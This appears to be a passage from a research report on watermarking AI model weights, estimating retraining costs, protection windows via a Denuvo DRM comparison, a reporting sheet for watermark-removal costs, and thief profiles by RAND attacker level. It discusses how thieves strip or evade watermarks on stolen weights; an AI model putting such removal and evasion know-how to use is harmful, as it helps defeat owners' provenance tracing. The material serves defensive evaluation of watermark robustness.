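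Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed for image classifiers. Anyone can rent a cheaper chip, but a better training method lowers B only for people who know it. Karpathy took most of his improvements from a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, training took 45 minutes in early 2024 and three minutes by January 2025. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) reports a record of 81 seconds, reached after dozens of failed experiments. The code is public, so a newcomer can skip those experiments.

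Frontier developers keep many of their methods private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computing needed to reach the same capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. A thief who knows only public methods would therefore have to spend much more on retraining than a leading laboratory would, which raises the limit on the protection a watermark can give against that thief.

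### Old capabilities get cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Although the price of matching an existing model falls, building a new best model becomes more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites growth of about 1.3 times a year in the computing a dollar buys. Together these figures imply that the cost of the largest runs nearly quadruples each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a lower figure of 2.5 times for growth in investment.

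Both trends fit the results in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. Among the models it studied, compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Better methods helped most below the frontier, where developers were matching capabilities that others had already reached.

Each new flagship model therefore starts with a higher ceiling than the last, but that ceiling then begins to fall. A developer that uses its next model's budget to judge the watermark on a two-year-old model will greatly overstate what the watermark protects.

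### How fast the cost falls

Nobody retrains frontier models every year to see what they cost, so researchers infer the rate from models that developers released for other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted standard texts. They treated progress as if it enlarged both the model and its training data:

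N_eff = N e^(at) and D_eff = D e^(ct).

Here t is the number of years, and a and c are growth rates fitted to the data. Under the 6ND rule, the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of e^(a+c) each year. The central estimate is that it halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold drop each year that is usually rounded to threefold.

That estimate covers only pretraining. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. One of the paper's authors concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this could be a serious flaw, because a critic, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

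Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. They modelled capability as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of training operations, k is the return on extra computing, and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, because within each family the recipe stays the same and only the computing changes. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed score therefore fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times a year.

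The range is wide, from 1 to 50 times, mostly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies about 20 times a year, and the researchers don't know why it differs so much from the two older families. They also tried to exclude distilled models, although somebody who wants a cheap replacement has a strong reason to use distillation.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025, including distilled ones. For each of a series of benchmark scores, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less computing than any before them. The computing needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average of the lines. A thief training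 a replacement for a stolen model has to catch up to it, so this kind of measurement is the most relevant, but it is also the noisiest.

Later estimates haven't settled the rate. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from this month, uses a factor of 3.22, but that figure comes from the falling price of running open models, not of training them.

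The decline may also not follow a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained old and new designs at several sizes and found that the newer ones save far more computing in large runs than in small ones. At the smallest scale, the tested improvements together cut the computing needed by a factor of about eight. Extrapolated to runs of 10²³ operations, the factor exceeds 20,000, though the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues on this basis that the usual formula for algorithmic progress is misspecified. If so, the decline in the cost of retraining any one model should slow, because each successive replacement takes a smaller run, and smaller runs benefit less from the new methods.

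### A $100 million replacement after two years

If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a replacement that costs B₀ today will cost B₀ ÷ gᵗ after t years. The table starts from $100 million of computing. The last column also includes the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware, since the estimates above are in operations rather than dollars.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after two years | With cheaper hardware as well |
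|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $11 million | $6.6 million |
| 6 times | $2.8 million | $1.6 million |
| 10 times | $1 million | $590,000 |
| 16 times | $390,000 | $230,000 |
| 60 times | $28,000 | $16,000 |

The 60-fold rate depends heavily on one trend line, the one for a score of 45, which shows a decline of about 30,000-fold a year based on six models released within seven months. Without that score, MIRI's weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold a year. Trends fitted over such short periods can give absurd results. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computing. Repeated every month, that gain would amount to a 240-million-fold improvement in a year, but it mostly reflects a difference between the two companies.

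Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised other problems. Later models may do better on benchmarks because their developers trained for those benchmarks. Reasoning models also seem to need little computing to train, partly because they use more each time they answer. The post's author expects about 20 times per year rather than 60, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Even the main critic thought three times was too low for catch-up progress, and gave a forecast for one model that works out to about 13 times over the following year.

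The $28,000 figure also looks doubtful when compared with real models. At the chip speed and price assumed for the 70-billion-weight model, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. $28,000 buys 2 × 10²² operations, about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama-2-7B. Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5's performance five months later, took nearly 300 times as many operations as $28,000 buys.

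Computing is also only part of the cost of training. If $30 million of the $100 million pays for staff who are still needed two years later, the replacement costs about $32 million at the six-fold rate and just over $30 million at the 60-fold rate. Public training recipes can reduce the staff cost, but nobody has measured how quickly.

For computing costs alone, a 3- to 20-fold fall each year seems a reasonable range, and a developer should check whether its conclusion about a watermark holds at both ends.

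Falling training costs also affect a thief deciding today, who could wait and train a model later instead of stealing one. Suppose training costs $100 million now, that cost falls six-fold a year, and the thief loses $5 million in income for each month without the model. Waiting seven months would cost about $70 million, half for training and half in lost income. Using the stolen copy now therefore saves this thief at most about $70 million, rather than the full $100 million.

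### Why a weaker ceiling makes a mark look stronger

As retraining gets cheaper, a mark becomes more likely to pass the retraining standard, even though the mark itself hasn't improved. Suppose the earlier mark still costs $21 million to strip, including lost quality, while a replacement model costs $100 million today and that cost falls by a factor of six each year. Everything else stays as in the first example, including the model's value of $300 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

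| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's saving, S | 100 | 16.7 | 2.8 |
| Cost of stripping the mark | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Does the mark pass? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How much the mark reduces the thief's gain | 21 | 16.7 | 2.8 |

After about ten months, training a replacement becomes cheaper than removing the watermark from a stolen copy, so the watermark starts to pass. From then on a rational thief leaves the mark alone, but only because the stolen model is no longer worth the cost of removing it. The owner is no better off, since the would-be thief can now compete using a model trained from scratch, which the watermark does nothing to prevent.

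A mark can pass the standard and still protect very little value. A developer could get a pass by choosing a later date or assuming that training costs will fall faster, so a reported pass needs to include the date and the size of the saving.

### Does removal get cheaper at the same rate?

No one seems to have tracked the cost of removing a particular watermark over several years, so we have to use the causes of falling training costs to infer how it has changed relative to retraining. Cheaper chips reduce the computing costs of removal and retraining by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

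Better training methods should help retraining more than they help watermark removal. Some also speed up fine-tuning, and better public data makes it easier to repair a stripped model. But a thief has to work with the stolen model at its full size, while a newly trained model that performs as well can be smaller. MIRI's post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It uses about 3 billion weights per token instead of 72 billion, so fine-tuning the older model takes about 24 times as much compute per token.

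If removal benefits only from cheaper chips, the gap between training and removal costs narrows, but for a weak watermark it is still large after two years. In the earlier example with 70 billion weights, training cost $8.75 million and removal $29. If better methods cut training costs six-fold each year and cheaper chips cut both costs 1.3-fold, then after two years an equally capable model would cost about $144,000 to train and removal would cost about $17. At those rates, the two costs would meet after seven years, at less than $5 each.

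The cost of retraining falls fairly steadily, but the cost of removal can collapse as soon as somebody publishes a better method, as it did for Uchida's mark. A mark that passes because retraining has become cheap can therefore quickly fail again.

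## Deciding how long the watermark must hold

A watermark that will eventually fail can still be good enough if it holds while the model earns most of its money. Video game publishers already pay for copy protection that they expect somebody to break, because most of a game's sales come soon after release. One researcher has estimated what each week of delay in breaking it is worth.

### What a few weeks of protection are worth

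According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the best-known product is Denuvo, which Irdeto sells to publishers of PC games. Denuvo adds checks to a game's code that stop unlicensed copies from running. Cracking the game means removing those checks, which takes so much work that few people try. Denuvo first appeared in 2014, in FIFA 15.

William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games that came out on Steam, an online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and December 2022. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he used Steam reviews and player counts as stand-ins for sales. He compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games that nobody had cracked. The games-industry site WN Hub gives his estimates of how much a game loses in total:

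| When the crack appears | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Almost none |

Slashdot reports an average of 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks.

Six weeks of protection therefore prevent about three-quarters of the loss from piracy. The estimates roughly fit a loss that halves every three weeks, which would leave about 1% at week twelve, when a game has few sales left to lose. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at little cost, and might gain buyers who dislike it.

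These estimates depend on how similar the compared games were. If crackers target the most popular games first, and the comparison doesn't fully account for that, the true loss is larger. Even so, a game cracked in its first week earned about 80% of what it would have earned with Denuvo intact.

### Denuvo in 2025 and 2026

Denuvo protected the games of 2025 well. The first major one to be fully cracked was Doom: The Dark Ages, which someone using the name voices38 cracked in early 2026. Resident Evil Requiem, a 2026 release, followed within 40 days. Full cracks usually take months, but Ganesan (2026) reports in *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release* that voices38 claimed to need only about two weeks per game with tools built earlier. Schechter warned about this kind of reuse in a footnote.

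By then, pirates could already play Requiem without a full crack. A group called DenuvOwO had left Denuvo in the game and used a program running beneath Windows to make Denuvo's checks return the same results as on a legitimate copy. *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that this kind of bypass defeated Requiem's protection within hours. Players had to turn off some Windows security features to use it. By 27 April 2026, nobody knew of a Denuvo game that pirates hadn't cracked or bypassed, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН in *Хакери вперше "зламали" всі ігри з сумнозвісним Denuvo, але є нюанс* (2026).

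In watermarking terms, the bypass is evasion. It cut the time Denuvo could protect a new game from months to hours, even though removing Denuvo was still slow. An owner who tests only removal could likewise overestimate how long a watermark will hold.

Requiem sold five million copies in its first five days and only another million by 16 March. That fits the pattern of early sales, but it doesn't show that the bypass was harmless, because nobody knows how many copies the game would have sold without the bypass, and Capcom, the publisher, makes only about half its game sales on PC.

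Some publishers remove Denuvo once early sales are over. IO Interactive took it out of the Steam version of 007 First Light two months after launch, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026). Others keep it much longer. Maruccia notes in *Doom* that the publisher of Black Myth: Wukong, a 2024 game, was still paying for a licence. Model developers have less reason to remove a watermark early, because a good one doesn't slow the model down or annoy customers.

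### How long models stay valuable

A model can lose its technical lead quickly. Epoch AI found that the top-scoring model on its Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, while GPT-5 led for 61.

These figures slightly understate how long leads lasted, because Epoch AI counted any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when it was too small to be statistically meaningful. Leads seem similarly short on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, but the only source for this here is AIGazine, which is much weaker than Epoch AI. It reports that top models keep first place for about 35 days and mostly leave the top five within five months.

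Customers keep paying for models long after those models stop being the best available. The table uses retirement dates from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. Google's date is the earliest it might retire the model.

| Model | Release | Retirement | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | October 2026 | 16 |
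| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |

GPT-5's commercial life is about eight times as long as its time in the lead. But a retirement date shows only how long a developer kept a model available, and most of the revenue may have come much earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to drop GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. That was 11 months before the model's retirement date for businesses that had built software on it.

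Companies that offer other developers' models can drop them sooner. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Opus 4.6 for removal from Copilot, its programming assistant, on 1 September, about seven months after the model's release. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives Claude Opus 5 only about four months.

A stolen copy can also stay useful after the original is retired. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, but a thief with spare hardware doesn't face that constraint.

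### Calculating the protection window

The protection window is the time it takes to earn a chosen share of the model's value. Suppose monthly earnings halve every h months and the model stops earning after L months. The share earned by month T is then

share = (1 − 2^(−T/h)) ÷ (1 − 2^(−L/h)).

As an example, take a model with GPT-5's 16-month life and suppose its earnings halve every four months. Four months is a guess, based on the average time open models have taken to catch up. To protect 80% of the value, the developer needs

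1 − 2^(−T/4) = 0.8 × (1 − 2^(−4)) = 0.75,

which gives a window of T = 8 months. Developers don't publish monthly sales for each model, so it is worth trying other rates of decline. The last three columns give the window in months.

| Earnings halve every | To protect 50% | To protect 80% | To protect 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.0 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| 4 months | 3.7 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| 8 months | 5.4 | 10.6 | 14.4 |
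| Never | 8.0 | 12.8 | 15.2 |

The value a game publisher could lose to piracy halves roughly every three weeks, so protection that holds for about seven weeks covers 80% of it. The watermark in the example has to hold five times as long.

The seven-week median lead would be too short a window. At the four-month rate, a model earns only about a quarter of its value in that time. Requiring the watermark to hold for the full 16 months would be too demanding, because the last eight months bring in only 20% of the value.

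The choice of 80% is arbitrary, so it helps to calculate the remaining value in dollars. If the model is worth $300 million to a thief over its whole life, a thief kept away for eight months can still earn $60 million. Removing the watermark cost $21 million in the earlier example, including lost quality, so removal could still be profitable at that point unless the thief had a good replacement for the model.

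How long the watermark must hold also depends on when someone steals the weights. If the theft happens four months after release, 47% of the model's value is still to come, and the watermark must hold for another seven months to protect 80% of that. The falling cost of retraining can shorten this time further.

### Where the comparison with games fails

Denuvo stops a pirate from playing the game at all, but a watermark doesn't stop a thief from running a stolen model. The thief can earn money from it while the owner notices the copy, tests it and gets a court to act, and all that time is lost from the period the watermark is meant to protect.

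Irdeto's lawsuit shows how slow this can be. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026) reported the case against voices38 in September, about five months after the full crack of Requiem. By Volckmann's estimates, the game's valuable weeks were long over by then. Irdeto was still asking a court to help identify voices38, according to Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026). But the lawsuit may have affected others, because DenuvOwO announced soon afterwards that it was giving up.

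Suppose the owner of the model in the example takes two months to notice a copy launched at release, one month to test it, and six months to get a court order. By then the thief has earned 84% of the model's value, and shutting the service down saves only the remaining 16%. To save half the value, the owner would have to complete all three steps in 3.7 months.

The delay also weakens deterrence. In the earlier rule, the thief's loss if caught, L, included the value of the model. In the example, the model is worth $300 million at the start but only about $47 million after nine months. To keep L at $400 million, damages and fines would have to make up the difference, so the owner needs a remedy that takes back past earnings as well as one that stops future use.

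The owner does have one advantage over a game publisher. A crack ends a game's protection, but removing a watermark doesn't erase evidence the owner has already collected. If a neutral expert records a match in month three and the thief strips the mark in month four, the record still exists. The mark only has to survive until someone has run a convincing test, not until the end of the court case. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models, so it should be able to compare a suspect copy with the original years later.

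This advantage is lost if the thief strips the mark before anyone can test the copy. Voices38 needed two weeks per game even with ready-made tools, but a thief may be able to remove a weak watermark in hours, before putting the model online. A watermark could hold for the eight-month window only if the thief needs months to find a method that works, or if removal takes nearly as much work as training.

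The difficulty of finding a way to remove a watermark protects a model only until somebody publishes a method. Thieves can then also use that method on copies they stole earlier. When DenuvOwO's bypass spread, Irdeto said it was working on countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware. A model developer can put a better watermark in its next model, but it can't update weights that somebody has already copied.

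A window based on revenue also doesn't measure how long a stolen model stays dangerous. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, even though it trails the best closed models in hacking. Anyone may download GLM-5.3, so no theft was involved, but a stolen model with the same skills could do the same damage after its paying customers had stopped using it.

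A developer that wants to trace such a copy needs the watermark to last as long as someone could use the copy to do harm, possibly for years after the model stops making money.

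## Reporting a removal cost that others can check

Suppose a paper reports that its method removed a watermark from a 70-billion-weight model for $29. Even if the figure is correct, it could mislead a developer, because it doesn't show how many runs failed first, what the model can no longer do afterward, or how the researchers decided that the watermark was gone. Other people can check a removal cost, and update it when prices change, only if the paper gives the quantities used to calculate it.

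### A reporting sheet

| Line | What to report |
|---|---|
| Models | Name and size of each model, and the tokens that removal took at each size |
| Compute | Operations, chip-hours and share of the original training run, for one successful run and for all runs together |
| Data | Amount, number of labelled examples, and how closely the data resembles the original training data |
| Labour | Working days, including time spent developing the method |
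| Capability loss | Scores before and after on each task, as well as the average |
| Detection | Threshold, when and how the testers set it, false-positive rate, and match scores before and after |
| Attacker | What the attacker knew, how many attempts it made, how many worked, and whether it could tell |
| Evasion | How far filters lower the match score, and how much quality they cost |
| Comparison | The replacement a thief would otherwise use, and its cost |
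| Date and prices | Date of the tests, and the price of a chip-hour, a working day and an example |

Lukas and colleagues advise reporting the running time of removal relative to retraining. Unlike dollar figures for compute, this ratio and operation counts don't go out of date quickly.

The source of the data matters as well as the amount. Lukas and colleagues trained new models on labelled pictures from a different collection. On CIFAR-10 almost all the watermarks survived, and on ImageNet the new model was too inaccurate to be useful. If a paper reported only the number of pictures, readers couldn't tell why the removal failed.

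They also noticed that inserting some watermarks made a classifier forget an entire class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.1%, so they recommend checking each class separately. Removal could do similar damage. For a language model, the equivalent check is a separate score for each task. The score before removal should come from the marked model, because that is what a thief has. Nasery and colleagues instead measured how much their attacks harmed unmarked models. This separates the attack's damage from the watermark's, but it doesn't directly measure how much performance a thief would lose.

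A detection threshold has to suit the model being tested. When Lukas and colleagues tested 100 random keys on each of their unmarked models, the threshold for Le Merrer and colleagues' watermark was 53% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet. Using the CIFAR-10 threshold on ImageNet would flag unmarked models as watermarked far too often.

Others also need the test materials to check a removal cost. Sun and colleagues compared their watermark with an older scheme, Chain&Hash. In that scheme, the owner asks a model ten secret questions, each with a preset answer drawn from a list of 256, and claims the model if at least two answers match. An innocent model picking answers from the list at random would reach two matches about 7 times in 10,000. Sun and colleagues could state this rule exactly, but they had to rebuild the list because the official Chain&Hash release didn't include all of it. A tester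 can publish a key made for the test, even though an owner has to keep a key secret while it is in use. Lukas and colleagues released their code and all their results.

The line describing the attacker has to include whether the attacker could check that the removal worked. A tester with the secret key can try 200 settings and pick the one that worked, but a thief without the key can't tell which one did. The thief could put a practice mark of the same kind into the model and tune the removal method on that, but the practice mark may be easier to remove than the real one.

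The date matters because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the removal cost, and a cheaper method may appear later.

### Errors that make a reported cost misleading

The most common error is probably testing only ordinary fine-tuning and then calling the watermark robust. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes continued fine-tuning as historically the main robustness test for many schemes. Researchers also tend to reuse each other's tests. For instance, Chen and colleagues follow two earlier papers in fine-tuning on Alpaca and on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations.

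A robustness table that lists only things a normal customer might do is a sign of this error. The main table in *From Bits to Beliefs* covers fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization. Readers should also look for an adaptive test. Sun and colleagues make that check easier by reporting fine-tuning and distillation separately from deployment changes and active attacks.

Papers that present a successful attack often leave out the search for settings, including how many the researchers tried. The signs are an exact learning rate and number of steps with no account of how the researchers found them, or different settings for each model. Watermark designers can make the opposite mistake by trying an attack at one setting, seeing it fail, and reporting that the mark survived without saying how many settings they tried.

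Some papers divide the removal cost by the developer's training budget, an amount no thief would pay for retraining, and don't mention open models, distillation or the date of the estimate. A removal cost of $1 million looks low against a budget of $8.75 million, but it may be enough to deter a thief who could use a good open model instead.

When a paper covers several model families, readers can easily miss that it tested only one model size. Tests on five models from five companies can't show how removal cost changes with size if all five have about 7 billion weights. The deliberate attacks in *SELF* have this limitation. Nasery and colleagues tested two sizes, which is better, but both were far smaller than frontier models.

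The last error is to choose the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose a stripped model still matches 35 of 100 secret prompts. An attacker could then set the threshold at 40 and report that the mark is gone, while a designer could set it at 30 and report that it survived. A threshold is suspect if no false-positive calculation supports it, or if it falls conveniently between two groups of test scores. The threshold in *SELF*, for example, is only just above the largest distance between related models in its tests. The designers may have had an independent reason for choosing it, but a fair test would use models they hadn't measured when they chose it.

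### The sheet for a 70-billion-weight model

This example uses the 70-billion-weight model from earlier, for which one removal run cost $29. The thief and all the test results are invented. The thief expects to earn $40 million from the model: $20 million from programming, $15 million from customer support and $5 million from translation.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | 7 billion weights (40 million tokens to remove the mark) and 70 billion (50 million tokens) |
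| Compute | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations and 14.6 H100-hours per run; 2,900 H100-hours for 200 runs, or 0.07% of the original training run |
| Data | 50 million tokens of unlabelled public text, plus 900 expert-written programming examples for repair |
| Labour | 120 working days |
| Capability loss | Programming 5%, customer support 2%, translation 2%; average 3% |
| Detection | Claim at 30 or more matches out of 1,000 prompts, fixed before the first run; false-positive rate below one in a million; matches fell from 960 to 11 |
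| Attacker | Knew the scheme but not the key; 190 runs on a practice mark, then 10 on marks with unknown keys, of which 9 worked; only the owner could check those 10 |
| Evasion | Filters cut matches to 80 at a 4% loss of quality, so the owner could still claim the model |
| Comparison | $8.75 million of compute to retrain, or an adapted open model |
| Date and prices | October 2026; $2 per H100-hour, $2,000 per working day, $100 per example |

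The false-positive rate is based on the assumption that an innocent model has a 1% chance of matching each prompt, independently of the others. Such a model would average ten matches, so the stripped model's 11 are consistent with chance.

If nine out of ten removal attempts succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A thief with one copy therefore still runs some risk that the watermark is there.

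The next table converts the sheet's entries into money. The low column is for a thief who has a finished recipe, needs one run and does little damage. The high column is for a team that works for months and does much more damage.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Compute for removal | $29 | $5,800 | $29,000 |
| Compute for testing the copies | $19 | $3,900 | $19,000 |
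| Labour | $20,000 | $240,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Data | $0 | $90,000 | $500,000 |
| Lost capability | $200,000 | $1,400,000 | $5,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$220,000** | **$1,740,000** | **$6,550,000** |

Testing means generating 10 million tokens with each copy, at a tenth of the speed chips reach in training. The labour figures are for 10, 120 and 500 working days, and the data figures are for 0, 900 and 5,000 examples. The cost of lost capability is each job's value multiplied by the share lost. In the middle column, that is 5% of $20 million, 2% of $15 million and 2% of $5 million. The low column assumes a 1% loss in programming alone, and the high column assumes losses of 20%, 5% and 5%.

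Lost capability is the largest cost in every column and makes up about 80% of the middle total. Labour makes up 14%, and all the computing, including the 199 extra attempts, makes up less than 1%. Counting the attempts still matters because people need time to plan and check 200 attempts. A published recipe would remove most of the labour cost, but probably not the damage to the model.

A fair one-sentence report would be that removing this watermark costs between $0.2 million and $6.6 million, with a central estimate of $1.7 million, and that the weakest assumption is that a 5% lower programming score loses 5% of programming income. Customers might not notice the lower score, or they might leave for a better model. The central estimate would fall to about $940,000 if the thief lost 1% of that income, and rise to $4.7 million if the thief lost 20%. No other line in the middle column could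 change the total as much.

The range also shows when the evidence isn't good enough to decide whether the mark passes. The mark fails in all three columns against a thief who would otherwise spend $8.75 million on retraining. It fails in the low column but passes in the middle and high ones against a thief who saves only $1 million because a good open model exists.

### What guidelines and standards already cover

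No published guideline covers everything on the sheet. The table compares the five recommendations by Lukas and colleagues, the "attack budget" that Yan and colleagues use to compare removal methods, and a standard from the international non-profit MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence).

| Line | Lukas and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | MPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
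| Compute | Running time relative to retraining | Graded | Amount of fine-tuning, but not its cost |
| Data | Amount and labels | Graded | Amount used for distillation |
| Labour | – | – | – |
| Capability loss | Accuracy for each class | Graded | Only from inserting the mark |
| Detection | How to set the threshold | – | False positives and missed marks |
| Attacker's knowledge | – | Graded | Method known |
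| Number of attempts | Settings, but no count | – | – |
| Evasion | – | – | – |
| Date and prices | – | – | – |

Yan and colleagues grade each item as large, moderate or none. That is enough to rank attacks but not to price them.

MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025) sets out a step-by-step test procedure. The tester trains M unmarked networks and marks each one with D different messages, which makes M × D marked copies. The tester then modifies all the networks, marked and unmarked, and counts how often the detector is wrong. Modifying the unmarked networks as well shows whether the changes themselves cause false matches.

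The procedure also specifies how strong each modification should be. Fine-tuning can last for up to half as many passes through the data as the original training, so the removal ratio could reach about 0.5 if both use the same data. Other modifications include deleting up to 90% of the weights and distilling the network with up to a million examples.

However, the standard's false-positive figure is misleadingly low because it divides by all M × (D + 1) networks, although only the M unmarked ones can produce false positives. With ten unmarked networks and nine messages, there are 100 networks. If the detector wrongly flags two of the ten unmarked ones, the reported figure is 2%, but the real false-positive rate is 20%.

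The robustness test doesn't measure the quality of a network after modification, so deleting 90% of the weights can count as defeating the mark even if the network no longer works. The standard's section on computational cost covers only the computation the owner needs to insert and detect a mark. MPAI's first version had the same gap, and IEEE (2023), the engineering association, adopted that version as its own standard.

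The standard would also need changes before anyone could use it on large language models. MPAI's reference software handles only image classification, and the test of insertion cost requires at least ten times as many training examples as weights, or 700 billion for the model above. MPAI (2026) has since applied the procedure to three technologies, using five networks that classify, generate, enlarge or segment images.

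*Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (2025) introduced LeaFBench, a benchmark for language models. It contains 149 models, derived from seven base models with 13 techniques such as fine-tuning and quantization. This is far more variety than most papers cover on their own. But a fixed set of models can't test a new scheme against an attacker who adapts to it, so a good score doesn't establish a removal cost.

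*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses LeaFBench and scores fingerprints by AUC, the chance that a related pair of models gets a higher match score than an unrelated pair. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an owner needs one to make a claim, and two methods with the same AUC can differ greatly in use. If 90% of copies score above every innocent model and the rest score below them all, the AUC is 0.9 and the owner can identify 90% of copies with no false accusations. If every copy instead scores above 90% of innocent models but below the other 10%, the AUC is still 0.9, but the owner can't identify any copy without accusing at least 10% of innocent models. The paper also reports a partial AUC, which covers only part of the range of thresholds. That helps if an owner would choose a threshold in that range, but the sheet still needs a single threshold, fixed in advance.

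## Applying the standard to hobbyist, commercial and state attackers

A watermark that stops one thief may do nothing against another, because thieves differ in what they save, what they can spend and what they fear. RAND, an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024):

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
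|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
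| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

An insider has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but already has access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report about protecting training methods, uses the same five definitions.

Hobbyists roughly belong at OC1 and OC2, commercial thieves at OC3 and states at OC4 and OC5. The budgets for these levels cover only the break-in, so a company that spends $1 million on stealing a model may have far more to spend on removing its watermark. The levels also don't account for how the thief plans to use the model.

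RAND's estimates, which roughly summarize expert opinion, suggest that few hobbyists would steal frontier weights themselves. Against a company with only basic security, RAND puts the chance that a bribe works at under 20% for OC1 and OC2 attackers and at 60–80% for OC3. It puts the chance of tricking staff at 40–60% even for OC1, but that is only one step in a theft. A hobbyist who has frontier weights more likely downloaded a leaked copy.

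### Three thieves with the same weights

Suppose a hobbyist, a company and a state all hold the same stolen closed frontier model, about the size of DeepSeek-V3. The figures are invented, though most of the company's figures come from earlier examples. V is the value of the stolen model minus the cost of hardware.

| | Hobbyist | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stolen model, V | $800 | $300 million | $1 billion |
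| Best replacement | Hosted open model | Adapted open model | Adapted open model |
| Compute to strip the mark | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Data to strip it | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Labour to strip it | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Value lost by stripping, ΔV | $40 | $15 million | $50 million |
| Chance of getting caught with the mark, p | About 0 | 60% | 2% |
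| Chance after stripping, p′ | About 0 | 5% | 1% |
| Loss if caught, L | $50,000 | $400 million | $100 million |
| **Worth of running the marked copy** | $800 | $60 million | **$998 million** |
| **Worth of stripping it first** | −$5 million | **$260 million** | $944 million |
| **Worth of using the replacement** | **$3,400** | $250 million | $600 million |

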